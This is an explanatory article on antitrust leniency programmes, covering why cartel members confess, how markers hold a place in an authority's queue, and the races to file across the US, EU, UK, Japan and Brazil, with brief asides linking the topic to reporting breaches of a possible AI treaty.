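# Leniency markers and first-to-file races across several antitrust authorities, and what they imply for reporting breaches of an AI treaty

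## Why cartel members confess, and why being first matters

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, limit output or divide up markets. Its members earn more than they would by competing, at the expense of customers, who pay more without getting a better product. Most countries ban cartels and leave enforcement to a competition authority, a public body that applies antitrust law. Examples are the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice and the European Commission, the European Union's executive.

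Many of these authorities reduce or waive the punishment for a company that confesses and helps to prove the case against the other cartel members. Leniency is the general term for any such reduction. Immunity means full release from the fine or prosecution, and as a rule only the first qualifying applicant gets it. US officials say "leniency" or "amnesty" for what Canada and the EU call immunity, according to *Use of Markers in Leniency Programmes* (2014), a staff paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

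Each authority keeps its own queue of leniency applicants for each cartel, ranked by order of arrival. A company that sold at cartel prices in twenty countries may therefore have to join twenty queues, with a rival ahead of it in some of them. The same problem would arise if governments signed an AI treaty and let companies report breaches both to national regulators and to an international body.

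### Why authorities need insiders

Cartels are hard for outsiders to detect. *The Perks of Being a Whistleblower* (Marco Colino, 2017) quotes the economist Patrick Rey: "firms know whether they collude; the agencies do not." A high price may reflect high costs, and final consumers, who often buy through intermediaries, seldom suspect anything. Cartel members know that they are breaking the law and hide it with coded language, encrypted messages and anonymous email accounts.

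Before leniency existed, authorities detected cartels largely through luck and complaints. The OECD cites a study by Hay and Kelley of 49 cartels that the US Department of Justice detected between 1963 and 1972. Grand jury investigations into other cases turned up 24% of them, complaints from competitors 20%, and complaints from customers 14%. A complaint may point to a suspicious price, but it rarely includes the dates of the cartel's meetings or the names of the people who attended, which a confessing member can supply.

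Some authorities have since come to rely almost entirely on confessions. In a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, all but two cases began with an immunity applicant (reported in Lapenta, *The future of leniency programmes*, 2023). The Commission is an extreme case, though. In Spain, leniency applications led to 36 of the 86 cartel decisions (42%) between 2010 and 2022.

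### The race in a two-firm example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two firms run a cartel and each will earn an extra €40 million if neither confesses. The authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel unaided, in which case it fines each firm €100 million. If both stay silent, each can therefore expect to gain 40 − (0.1 × 100) = €30 million. If only one confesses, it gives up the extra profit but pays no fine, so it ends at zero, while its partner pays €100 million. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect to lose €50 million.

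| Payoffs in € million | Firm B stays silent | Firm B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays silent** | A: +30, B: +30 | A: −100, B: 0 |
| **Firm A confesses** | A: 0, B: −100 | A: −50, B: −50 |

This situation is a prisoner's dilemma in only some cases, although the literature usually calls it one. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Here Firm A prefers silence if it is sure that Firm B will stay silent, since 30 beats 0. It prefers confession if it expects B to confess, since −50 beats −100. A's choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B's confessing. Silence is worth 30(1 − *q*) − 100*q* to A and confession is worth −50*q*, so confession becomes the better choice once *q* passes 37.5%.

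An authority can lower that threshold to about 17% by doubling the fine to €200 million. If it instead keeps the fine at its original level and raises the chance of unaided detection from 10% to 40%, joint silence is worth nothing, and A should confess if it has the slightest doubt about B. Beyond 40% the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and A should confess even if it trusts B completely. An authority that only waits for confessions, without investigating cartels itself, therefore weakens the incentive to confess. For this reason, the OECD's *Challenges and Co-Ordination of Leniency Programmes* (2018) lists a high risk of detection and significant sanctions among the preconditions for a working programme, along with transparent and predictable rules.

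The threshold also depends on the gap between the rewards for coming first and second. If a firm can still halve its fine by cooperating after its partner has confessed, coming second costs 50 instead of 100, and A will stay silent until *q* reaches about 55%. Uncertainty about the reward for coming first raises the threshold even more. The European Commission's original 1996 programme offered the first applicant a reduction of between 75% and 100%, and later ones up to 50%. If A expects only the minimum of 75% for coming first, the threshold rises to about 81%. According to the OECD, the worry at the time was that firms held back until an investigation was already under way.

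Most authorities still reward later applicants, because they need the evidence. The first firm to apply may be a minor member of the cartel that attended few meetings, and a second account can corroborate the first. Of the 38 jurisdictions that answered an OECD survey (2025), only Brazil, Costa Rica, Israel and the United States offered later applicants no reduction within their leniency programmes. Even the US Department of Justice recommends lower penalties at sentencing for later firms that cooperate.

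In large cases, the difference between confessing first and second can exceed a billion euros. The truck maker MAN revealed a cartel to the European Commission and escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion, while Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco cooperated later and got only reductions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses MAN's immunity as an example in adapting antitrust tools to collusion between AI agents. More recently, the immunity applicant in the car starter battery cartel avoided a reported $1.13 billion fine, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's review of cases from 2025, *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

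To get immunity, a firm usually has to apply before the authority has enough evidence of its own, as well as before other cartel members. The OECD reports that two Polish truck dealers that applied for leniency had their fines halved but did not get immunity, because the Polish authority already had enough evidence. In the same survey, 19 jurisdictions had refused or withdrawn immunity at least once in five years. Some applicants had offered too little evidence, and others had asked for leniency while denying that they belonged to the cartel. Most programmes also exclude firms that coerced others into joining. A firm that takes the time to investigate itself thoroughly before applying may lose first place. Most authorities now reduce this risk with markers, which hold a firm's place in the queue for a limited time.

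### From one application a year to one a month

The US Department of Justice started the first leniency programme in 1978, but few companies used it. A firm had to come forward before any investigation began, and officials could still refuse it. They weighed seven conditions, including whether they would probably have found the cartel anyway, which an applicant could hardly judge. Marco Colino counts seventeen applicants in fifteen years, ten of whom received immunity.

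In 1993 the Department rewrote the policy. Immunity became automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation, which made the reward for confessing first in the payoff table certain. A first applicant could also obtain immunity after an investigation had started, and the protection extended to directors and employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to an average of more than one a month, according to the OECD.

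Marco Colino writes that applications took years to start arriving, probably because no company wanted to be the first to test the new promise. In 1999 the French company Rhône-Poulenc helped the Department break up a vitamin cartel, for which Hoffmann-La Roche paid a criminal fine of $500 million and BASF paid $225 million. About 90% of the $5 billion in US antitrust penalties between 1996 and 2010 came from investigations that involved a leniency applicant.

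Other governments copied the American model. The European Commission adopted its programme in 1996 and revised it in 2002 and 2006. Korea followed in 1997 and South Africa in 2004. *Evaluating Antitrust Leniency Programs*, by Borrell, Jiménez and García, traced the spread through a sample that grew to 59 countries. The share with a programme rose from 3% in 1998 to three in four, or about 44 countries, by 2011. In 2018 the OECD put the worldwide number at more than 60, and all 38 jurisdictions in a later OECD survey had one.

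The popularity of leniency programmes is weak evidence that they prevent cartels. Nobody can count hidden cartels, so a rise in confessions may mean that the programme works or that there are more cartels. Nathan Miller's study of the United States found that cartel discoveries rose after the 1993 reform and then fell sharply, as we would expect if firms had begun to avoid forming cartels. An early study of the EU's 1996 programme found no sign that it had made collusion harder, though Marco Colino describes later work on the revised programme as more encouraging.

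Borrell and colleagues used surveys of business executives to estimate that a leniency programme raises the perceived effectiveness of competition law by 10% to 21%. That result depends heavily on method. Their simplest comparison of countries before and after adoption showed an effect close to zero, and the larger figures appeared only after they corrected for the kinds of country that choose to adopt. The case that leniency uncovers cartels is much stronger than the case that it deters them. But leniency has recently contributed less to detection, since applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021.

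### Prison or fines

The penalties a cartel member can avoid by confessing depend on the legal system. In a criminal system, such as that of the United States, prosecutors bring cartel members before a court, which can fine the company and often jail the individuals responsible. In an administrative system, such as the European Commission's, the authority itself usually decides whether there was a breach and imposes the fine, subject to appeal. The Commission can fine companies heavily but cannot send anyone to prison.

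In the OECD survey, 45% of jurisdictions could imprison individuals for cartel conduct and 42% could impose criminal fines on companies. New Zealand made cartel conduct a crime in April 2021, with prison terms of up to seven years, while Denmark replaced criminal proceedings against companies with civil ones. Some countries use both criminal and administrative proceedings. In 2021 a Tokyo court convicted three companies and seven individuals of rigging bids for hospital medicines. It fined each company ¥250 million and gave the individuals prison sentences of 18 months or two years. The Japan Fair Trade Commission then opened its own administrative case and ordered a further payment of ¥400 million.

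The threat of prison changes the race to confess because a company can pay a fine but cannot serve a sentence for its managers. Marco Colino argues that the temptation to seek leniency is greatest where jail is possible. That holds only if leniency covers the people who must supply the evidence. Managers who expect the company to go free and the prosecutor to charge its staff have good reason to keep quiet, and the 1993 American reform addressed this fear.

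### One cartel, many authorities

Ten jurisdictions had competition laws in 1950, and more than 110 had them by the time the article *Criminalizing Cartels* appeared. Their powers overlap because most of them claim jurisdiction over any cartel that does harm in their territory, regardless of its members' nationality or where they met. US courts have applied this "effects doctrine" since the 1945 *Alcoa* judgment. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, which allowed the Commission to act against foreign producers that had agreed prices abroad and then charged them to European customers.

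A worldwide cartel thus commits a separate offence in each market it affects, and each authority can punish it for the effects in its own territory. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, for example, fixed prices in the 1990s. Christie's and its chief executive, Christopher Davidge, won leniency in the United States, where Sotheby's and its head, Alfred Taubman, were convicted. There were also penalties under Canadian and EU law, and Davidge had to file for leniency again in the EU. Authorities sometimes coordinate their fines to avoid counting the same harm twice, but immunity from one does not bind the others. A single application may even set off investigations elsewhere, according to the 2018 OECD paper, so a company has reason to apply in several places at once or in none.

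Since 2004, under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission and the national competition authorities have all enforced the same EU ban on cartels. They form the European Competition Network (ECN), through which they divide up cases. A single national authority can handle a cartel that mainly affects its own territory, and two or three can act in parallel. The Commission is normally best placed to act when a cartel affects competition in more than three member states. If it opens formal proceedings, the national authorities lose their power to apply EU cartel law to that case.

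The European Competition Network divides cases among the Commission and the national authorities, but each runs its own leniency programme with its own queue. A company that confesses early often cannot know which authority will handle its case, and being first with the Commission does not make it first with the Italian or Spanish authority.

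## How a marker reserves a place in the queue

A company that discovers its own part in a cartel rarely has the evidence ready when it wants to claim first place in the queue. A marker lets it claim that place immediately and provide the evidence later. The OECD defines a marker as an acknowledgement that records the date and time of the application.

A marker protects the place and nothing else. The company still has to pass through the later stages before it is safe from punishment.

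| Stage | What the applicant has supplied | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker** | Basic facts about a suspected cartel | First place until a deadline |
| **Full application** | All the evidence the authority requires | A claim to immunity, which the authority assesses |
| **Conditional immunity** | Evidence that meets the authority's standard | A promise of immunity if it keeps cooperating |
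| **Final immunity** | Cooperation until the case ends | Release from the fine or prosecution |

In the United States, the Department of Justice issues a conditional leniency letter once the applicant qualifies. It sends a final letter only after all prosecutions have ended and the applicant has compensated its victims, according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Markers* (2015), which records what officials from many countries said in December 2014. The European Commission grants conditional immunity during the investigation and confirms or denies immunity in its final decision.

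The European Commission rarely withdraws conditional immunity. By October 2022 it had done so once, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022). The Italian tobacco company Deltafina lost its immunity because it had told other cartel members about its application before the Commission could carry out its inspections.

### Applying early or investigating properly

A company that applies on the first day of its enquiries may not know which products the cartel covered, or whether there was a cartel at all. But even a short delay is risky. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2017), the second company to enquire about leniency had several times lost by only hours.

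Before it used markers, the Department issued conditional leniency letters much earlier, often before the company had investigated its own conduct, so the letters referred to "possible" price fixing or bid rigging. Markers allowed the Department to hold a place for a company that was still unsure and to insist on a confession before issuing the letter, so it dropped the word "possible" from its model letters.

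Authorities still have to decide how much information to ask for at the start. If they ask for little, more companies come forward, and sooner, but some reports turn out to be false alarms. Scott Hammond, then a senior official at the Department, estimated in 2012 that a third of US leniency applicants never perfected their markers. He explained that most applicants had learned of the conduct only about a week before applying, and that some concluded after a closer look that nobody had broken the law.

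Asking for more information filters out these cases, but the company must then do the internal investigation that the marker was supposed to let it postpone. In 2006 the American Bar Association complained that the Commission's draft rules made applicants run "a pre-race obstacle course". A longer search before the first contact also lets more people inside the company learn that a confession is coming, and any of them might warn the other cartel members.

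### A marker at the US Department of Justice

First, a lawyer contacts the Department's Antitrust Division by email or voicemail and asks whether leniency is still available for a particular kind of conduct in a particular industry. US officials told the OECD roundtable that counsel could withhold the client's name until the Division confirmed that the place was available.

Under the Department of Justice's 2017 FAQs, counsel then had to supply four things to obtain a marker:

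- a report that they had found some information or evidence of a criminal antitrust violation by the client
- the general nature of the conduct
- the industry, product or service, in enough detail for the Division to check that nobody else had reported it
- the client's name.

Counsel who needed to verify something before naming the client could sometimes get an anonymous marker for two or three days.

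A marker required little evidence. An employee's account to a lawyer, after a compliance talk, of an overheard conversation about price fixing was enough. A subpoena or a search of the client's offices was not enough on its own, because it showed only that the Division suspected something. The Division could ask for more detail when it already had information about the cartel.

A first marker commonly lasted 30 days. The period depended on how many employees counsel had to interview, where the documents were, and whether the Division was already investigating. The Division could extend the marker if the applicant was making a good-faith effort to finish. US officials said at the OECD roundtable that markers and extensions were usually oral, because applicants did not want to create documents that opponents in a lawsuit could demand to see.

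The applicant must hand over documents and make witnesses available during this period, so the Division can start its own investigation well before the application is complete. The Division aimed to decide within six months whether an applicant qualified. William Baer, who chaired the roundtable and headed the Antitrust Division at the time, thought that large international cases took too long and that companies should put more resources into their internal investigations.

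To perfect the marker, the company had to admit to a crime. A company generally failed if it conceded only that someone might infer an agreement from its conduct and could not produce a single employee who would admit to one. Baer told the roundtable that companies used to request markers for conduct they considered lawful, in case the Division disagreed, and that the Division had responded by requiring an admission of wrongdoing. The 2017 FAQs required only signs of a violation for a marker and let the company wait until the conditional letter to make the full admission.

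The Department of Justice has since rescinded the 2017 FAQs, so anyone planning an application should check these details against their replacement. Its *Leniency Policy* page, updated in November 2025, lists FAQs from January 2023 and a policy from March 2024 as current. The Division reviews each application under the policy in force when the applicant received its marker, so the marker's date determines which rules apply as well as the applicant's place in the queue.

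### The duty to report promptly

In April 2022 the Department of Justice added a condition that corporate applicants for leniency must report themselves promptly, according to its *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. The older policy required a company to act promptly to end its part in a cartel once it discovered the cartel, but none of the six conditions for leniency before an investigation set a time for reporting it. A company can now be first in the queue and still fail to qualify because it waited too long, so even a company that trusts every other cartel member to stay silent has a reason to request a marker early.

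In its 2017 FAQs, the Division told counsel to ask for a marker as soon as possible, and officials have since pressed the point harder. In a speech published in March 2026, *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, the acting head of the Division's criminal enforcement warned companies against "weeks of deliberation, months of committee process". Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that on September 22, 2026 Glad urged companies to seek a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they finish an internal investigation. Companies now face more competition to report first, because in July 2025 the Division announced rewards for individual whistleblowers, who may now report a cartel before their employer does.

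The advice helps the Division hear about cartels sooner, but it is risky for the company. A conditional letter binds only the Antitrust Division, so it does not stop other prosecutors from charging the company with bribery. A company that applies in the first week of its enquiries may not yet know whether the documents that reveal a cartel also reveal bribery.

Speed is also hardest to achieve in some of the cases Glad had in mind. In September Glad discussed pricing software, where engineers, data scientists, salespeople and outside vendors may each know only part of the arrangement. Glad argued that this widens the pool of people who could report it. Because knowledge is divided in this way, the company probably also needs longer to work out what happened, which makes a 30-day marker harder to perfect.

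The head of the Department's separate Criminal Division, A. Tysen Duva, gave similar advice outside cartel law in May 2026, urging companies to disclose misconduct before completing their internal investigations, according to Sidley's *Don't Wait* (2026).

### A marker at the European Commission

Under the October 2022 guidance, a lawyer who is unsure whether some conduct counts as a secret cartel can discuss it with the Commission without naming the company or even the sector. The first point of contact is a Leniency Officer.

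A lawyer who wants to know whether immunity is still available has to name the product, though not the client. The lawyer must also commit the client to apply immediately, for immunity or for a marker, if immunity is available. Without that commitment, companies could use the enquiry to find out whether a rival had confessed and then take their time deciding what to do.

The Commission also accepts hypothetical applications, which suit a company that has evidence but wants to know whether it is good enough. The company submits a detailed list describing its evidence and states the cartel's sector, geographic scope and estimated duration. It does not have to identify itself or the other members yet. If the Commission confirms that the listed evidence would qualify for immunity, the company must hand it all over, and it receives immunity if the evidence matches the description.

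A company that still has to find its evidence needs a marker instead. EU officials told the OECD roundtable what the Commission asks for:

- an admission that the company took part in the suspected cartel
- the other participants, the estimated duration, and the products and territories affected
- any other authorities it has approached or plans to approach, with its consent for the Commission to talk to them
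- how it discovered the cartel and how it plans to gather the evidence.

The European Commission does not have to grant the request. When it introduced markers in 2006, it stressed that it would decide case by case whether a company had justified its request, and that it wanted companies to compete in providing evidence, "not in the race to simply get a place in the queue". By 2022, according to the Commission, its standard policy was to grant markers to applicants that met the conditions, so a company that meets them can now be fairly confident of getting one.

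The Commission also decides how long the marker lasts. In recent cases it has generally allowed one month, with longer periods for some international cartels. It can extend the marker if the company shows progress.

In the meantime, the company must keep its application secret and stop taking part in the cartel. If a sudden withdrawal might alert the other members, for instance because the company would miss a planned cartel meeting, the Commission may authorise some continued involvement until it has carried out its inspections.

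National authorities in the EU follow similar rules. The ECN+ Directive sets minimum standards for these authorities, and Article 21, in the chapter *Leniency Programmes for Secret Cartels*, requires every member state to make markers available to immunity applicants. The national authority sets the period case by case and must have discretion to refuse a marker, so a company can request one but isn't entitled to it. Article 21 lists information similar to what the Commission asks for, and the applicant has to supply it only "where available".

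### Backdating and missed deadlines

A marker works because the authority backdates whatever the company delivers before the deadline. Suppose Firm A obtains a marker on 1 March and has until 31 March to complete its application. Firm B files a complete application on 10 March, and Firm A delivers its evidence on 28 March. Under Article 21, the authority must treat A's evidence as if it had arrived on 1 March, so A is first and B can get at most a reduced fine.

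Backdating should also protect A if the authority gathers its own evidence after 1 March. A national authority in the EU can refuse immunity if it already had enough evidence for an inspection when it received the application. If it gathers that evidence on 15 March, A's application still counts from 1 March, at least when Article 21 is read together with the directive's conditions for immunity.

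If A misses its deadline and gets no extension, it loses this protection. Any evidence it submits on 5 April then counts only from that date, which puts B ahead. In the United States, the applicant can withdraw its marker, and the Department can withdraw it or let it expire if the applicant cannot meet the requirements. Brazil's competition authority can reject a weak application and open negotiations with the next company in line. Its officials told the OECD roundtable that this helps it concentrate on cases with good evidence.

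When an immunity applicant fails later in the process, the next company does not always move up. At the Commission, if the applicant breaks the conditions and forfeits its immunity, the other applicants keep their places and nobody gets immunity. The Commission therefore does not have to reorder the queue at the end of a case, but later applicants gain nothing if the first one misbehaves.

A company that applies to the Commission and learns that immunity is no longer available may withdraw its evidence or ask for a reduction of its fine instead. Even if it withdraws the evidence, the Commission can use its investigative powers to obtain the same documents.

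### When the cartel is wider than the marker

A marker covers only the conduct the company described, and early descriptions are often wrong. Suppose a car parts maker obtains a marker for price fixing in headlamps, and its lawyers then find emails about fixing mirror prices. Under the Department of Justice's 2017 FAQs, the marker could be extended to mirrors if both products were part of one conspiracy, provided the company had not tried to hide the wider conduct, was cooperating fully, and met the criteria for leniency on that conduct too.

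That last condition is a problem if a rival has reported the mirrors in the meantime, because the parts maker may no longer be first for them. If the mirrors turn out to be a separate conspiracy, the company needs a separate marker, which another company may already hold. It could then be immune for one product and face prosecution for the other, while its executives are already cooperating with the same prosecutors.

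A company cannot avoid this by seeking a marker for every product it sells, because it has to report facts that point to a violation, and the marker extends no further than those facts. If the investigation shows that the cartel was narrower than the company reported in good faith, the Department narrows the marker to match.

Article 21 is less specific. It backdates "any information and evidence" that the applicant supplies within the period, which could cover evidence about extra products. But it has no rule for a dispute with another company that reported those products first.

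### How marker systems differ

The broadest comparison of marker systems, by the OECD, found that 43 of 56 jurisdictions had markers as of July 2014. The figures are approximate because OECD staff worked from public sources, sometimes with translation software, and the competition authorities did not check the results.

| Feature, in 43 marker systems (2014) | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
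| Fixed list of information required | 31 | 12 | 0 |
| Anonymous approach | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| Markers for later applicants | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Extensions of the deadline | 15 | 14 | 14 |

The OECD found no clear marker system in Denmark, Estonia or Spain, but the ECN+ Directive now requires all three to offer one.

**Discretionary or automatic.** Of the 31 systems with a fixed list, 13 required the applicant to justify its request or explain how it came about. This lets an authority turn away a company that withheld its information until the cartel was already collapsing. But a company unsure whether its reasons will be accepted may delay its request until it has a better reason, such as a change of management.

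Germany, by contrast, granted markers automatically, by phone or fax if necessary, in German or English. German officials reported that this had not brought the flood of baseless requests critics had predicted. They reported 65 applications in 42 cases in 2013 and said that early contact helped them prevent leaks and the destruction of evidence. That experience counts against the strict approach. The Commission later began granting markers routinely, which suggests that it too saw little need to be selective.

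The OECD counted a system as open to anonymous approaches only if a lawyer could at least find out whether a marker was available without naming the client. Some authorities offer anonymous enquirers less, such as general guidance on how the programme works. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to back out if it decides that it did nothing wrong. The risk is that companies will enquire only to find out whether an investigation is under way, though the OECD thought this unlikely where reputable lawyers make the enquiry.

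In 2014, 25 of the 43 systems set the deadline case by case. The others had a standard period, which ranged from two weeks in Japan and Sweden to 90 days in Chile. Australia and New Zealand allowed 28 days, and Brazil, Canada, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States allowed about a month.

Austria and Germany allowed applicants no more than eight weeks to perfect a marker. Austrian officials told the roundtable that applicants had no difficulty meeting the limit, and German officials pointed out that a company could still add information after perfecting its marker. A rigid limit is harder to meet for a company whose documents and witnesses are scattered across several countries, so Japan would allow one or two months in complex cases or for foreign applicants. But every extension also gives more time for news of the application to leak and for other cartel members to destroy evidence.

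**Markers for later applicants.** Canada and the EU disagree about whether a company that is too late for immunity should be able to reserve second or third place. Canadian officials argued at the OECD roundtable that immunity helps uncover cartels, while reductions for later applicants help the authority finish the case efficiently. They also argued that companies value certainty and are more likely to cooperate if they know their place in the queue.

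EU officials replied that reserved places would give later applicants less reason to compete to provide the best evidence quickly. Their objection follows from how the Commission ranks these companies, which is by when they supply useful evidence and may differ from the order in which they applied. The first to provide evidence of "significant added value" gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the next 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%.

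Suppose Firm B asks for second place in week one and delivers some useful evidence in week five, while Firm C delivers strong evidence in week two. The Commission would put C in the top band. If the Commission gave markers to later applicants, B would keep second place, and C might have felt less urgency to deliver anything in week two because it knew that place was taken.

Each side's argument fits its own system. Where the order of arrival decides the discount, as in Canada, a company that cannot reserve its place risks getting a smaller one. An authority that bases the discount on the value of the evidence would, by reserving places, reward companies for something it does not need. Canadian officials said their markers had proved effective, but the roundtable summary gives no figures to support this. It also gives no evidence that such markers had slowed later applicants elsewhere.

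Germany combined the two approaches. It gave markers to later applicants, but when it set their reductions it still considered evidence they supplied after perfecting those markers, so a company with a reserved place had a reason to keep contributing. The ECN+ Directive leaves the choice to each member state, so a company that has lost the race for immunity may be able to reserve second place with one European authority but not another.

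## Filing with many authorities at once

A marker holds a place in line with only one authority, so a company that discovers a worldwide cartel has to decide where to file, in what order and how fast, usually before it knows how far the cartel reached.

Suppose Firm A makes industrial pumps and has just found emails in which its sales managers agreed on prices with Firm B and several other producers.

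### Choosing where to file

Firm A's lawyers start by listing the territories where customers bought the pumps, since the authority in each of them may claim jurisdiction.

The United Kingdom is a separate entry on that list. It has left the European Competition Network, and since the Brexit transition period ended in December 2020, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to pursue a cartel alongside the European Commission. A marker from the Commission does not hold a company's place with the CMA. Firm A also can't just send the CMA a copy of its Commission file. The CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) explains that each authority generally needs some information specific to it, such as evidence of how far the cartel affected its territory.

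If Firm A cannot file everywhere at once, it has to rank the authorities. The United States usually comes near the top because of the risk of prison, and the European Commission because of the size of its fines. After these two, the order depends on how much Firm A sold in each country and how heavily the local authority punishes cartels.

This ranking can change if somebody else might confess first. If Firm B's Brazilian subsidiary has just changed its management, Brazil may be more urgent than a country with higher fines where nobody seems likely to confess. One of Firm A's own employees may also apply first, because individuals and companies usually share one queue, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's manual on more than forty leniency programmes (ICC 2022). Even an employee who doesn't seek leniency can reduce the company's chances of getting it. The law firm Pillsbury's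 *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* warns that a whistleblower's report may let the US Department of Justice start investigating before the company contacts it. The strongest form of US leniency is available only if the Department hasn't heard about the cartel from any other source.

### Different demands, languages and deadlines

Authorities require different information, which makes it harder for lawyers to save time by preparing one set of facts for all of them. The OECD found that 31 marker systems had a fixed list of required information in 2014. Of these lists, 30 included the nature of the conduct and 29 included the other participants, but only 19 included which other authorities the applicant had approached or planned to approach. Norway required a clear description of the evidence and later checked that the evidence matched it, which was demanding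 enough that the OECD wondered whether it amounted to a full application.

A firm can wait until it meets the strictest authority's requirements and then file everywhere, or it can file with the easier authorities first and risk losing the race at the others. The OECD suggested that a single important authority with onerous or unclear requirements might discourage a company from reporting anywhere. It raised this as a hypothetical and cited no company that had held back for that reason.

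Some countries don't offer markers. In 2014 China, Russia, Pakistan and Ecuador had leniency programmes without them, and Argentina, Belarus and Sri Lanka had no leniency programme. That list is old, but the ICC reported in 2022 that some programmes still had no markers. In those countries, Firm A must either submit a full application with the evidence it has or keep investigating and risk a better-prepared rival filing first.

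Language adds to the delay. Under the Japan Fair Trade Commission's *Rules on Reporting Facts and Submitting Materials on Surcharge Reduction or Immunity* (2020), the applicant must report in Japanese and attach a translation to any material in another language. The European Commission, by contrast, lets companies file documents in any of the EU's 24 official languages through its online system, eLeniency, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *European Commission launches eLeniency*.

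Firm A will probably need local lawyers in several countries who know the language and the procedure. That makes it harder to keep the filing secret, and the OECD thought the risk of a leak might be especially high for a company trying to meet strict marker requirements in several jurisdictions.

The deadlines also differ. Suppose Firm A obtained all its markers on 12 January. Under the standard periods the OECD recorded in 2014, it would have until 27 January to complete its applications in India and Korea, until 9 February in Australia and until 12 April in Chile. Korea allowed extensions, but India did not clearly offer them. The deadline in a country where Firm A sold few pumps could therefore determine how fast it had to complete its whole internal investigation. Portugal made some allowance for this by considering whether an applicant was also cooperating with other EU authorities.

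### One filing day

Suppose Firm A's board approves the filings late on a Monday evening in January. Its lawyers have the paperwork ready and decide to contact each authority at 9 a.m. local time, when they expect someone to be at work.

| London time | Local time | Firm A's step | Time since the Tokyo filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 Tuesday | Tokyo, 09:00 | Emails its first report | – |
| 08:00 | Brussels, 09:00 | Requests a marker through eLeniency | 8 hours |
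| 09:00 | London, 09:00 | Telephones the CMA | 9 hours |
| 12:00 | Brasília, 09:00 | Has a local lawyer contact the Brazilian authority | 12 hours |
| 14:00 | Washington, 09:00 | Emails the Antitrust Division | 14 hours |

In Tokyo, the Japan Fair Trade Commission ranks Firm A by the time its computer records the firm's report. The commission then tells Firm A its rank and its deadline for submitting evidence. If the computer recorded Firm B's report a minute earlier, Firm B is first, provided it meets its own deadline.

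Firm A gains nothing by waiting for the office to open in Brussels. The European Commission's *Leniency applications* page directs companies to apply only through eLeniency or a dedicated email address, both of which record the exact time. The telephone lines, staffed from 09:00 to 17:00 on working days, are for informal questions and for conversations that do not identify the client. A call does not count as an application, so a lawyer who calls at 09:00 and applies at noon loses three hours. eLeniency is open around the clock, as the news site EUbusiness reported at its launch, but users must first register. A company that has not registered should apply by email.

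In London, the CMA requires the first contact to be by telephone. It reserves the caller's place from the first conversation or voicemail, so Firm B could have taken first place by leaving a message at three in the morning. The CMA usually needs one or two working days to confirm whether immunity is available, so Firm A may not know by the end of Tuesday whether it was first.

Brazil is more lenient toward firms that don't apply first. It gave markers to later applicants in 2014, so Firm A may still be able to reserve second place if a rival is already first.

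The widest gap is in Washington. At 8 p.m. on Monday there, or 01:00 in London, Firm B's lawyer leaves a message on the Department of Justice's voicemail line for leniency applications. If the Department dates the request from that message, as the CMA would, Firm B has beaten Firm A by 13 hours in the country that Firm A's managers fear most of the five. Firm B may have acted on a leak from Tokyo or found the same emails in its own files.

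Firm A could close the gap by filing everywhere at 14:00 London time, which would be 15:00 in Brussels, 11:00 in Brasília, 09:00 in Washington and 23:00 in Tokyo, where it would file by email. This would delay the Tokyo filing by 14 hours, during which Firm B could file there.

A better plan is to start all the filings at midnight. Firm A can email Tokyo and Washington, use eLeniency for Brussels and leave a voicemail in London within a few minutes. Only the Brazilian filing has to wait until morning, if a lawyer must contact the authority there during office hours. In 2014 the OECD listed time zones and office hours among the obstacles to simultaneous filing, and noted that companies might dislike reporting a cartel by email, voicemail or fax. Companies that accept those channels can now largely avoid the problem with the four authorities other than Brazil's, though they still need time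 to prepare.

A firm that files with every authority at once also has to commit to every application at once. The CMA will tell a lawyer whether guaranteed immunity is available only if the lawyer confirms instructions to apply for it, and the European Commission requires a similar commitment. Firm A would like to know whether it is first in Brussels before it confesses in London, but if it waits, Firm B may file in London first. In rare cases, the CMA will grant an anonymous marker for a short period while another authority confirms whether immunity is available there.

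Authorities also have reasons to prefer simultaneous filings. The CMA expects companies to apply to the relevant authorities at about the same time, and to deliver their evidence on similar schedules, so that the authorities can coordinate surprise inspections. If Japanese officials search Firm B's Tokyo office a month before anyone in Europe is ready, Firm B has a month to destroy documents in Europe. It also has a strong reason to apply immediately for leniency wherever no other firm has applied first.

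### When different companies come first

Suppose Firm B files first in Washington and Firm A files first everywhere else. In Brussels, Firm A has to admit its part in the cartel and keep supplying documents and witnesses. In Washington, it faces prosecution for the same cartel, with Firm B helping the prosecutors. The OECD asked how a company could "rebut in one jurisdiction what it has confessed in another".

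Firm A has three options, all poor. It can fight the American charges by denying that there was a cartel, but it would then contradict its statements in Brussels and might lose its immunity there. It can plead guilty in Washington and cooperate in return for a lower fine. Or it can contest only the points that its confession left open, such as whether the agreement affected American customers. The third option gives it a reason to be vague in Brussels about anything that concerns the United States.

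This happened in the cartel in wire harnesses, the cable bundles that connect a car's electrical parts. In January 2012 the Japanese authority fined Sumitomo Electric about ¥2.1 billion but spared Furukawa Electric, which had reported first. In July 2013 the European Commission did the reverse, giving Sumitomo full immunity and fining Furukawa about €4 million. Reporting first in Japan did not protect Furukawa in the United States either, where it agreed in 2011 to plead guilty and pay a $200 million fine.

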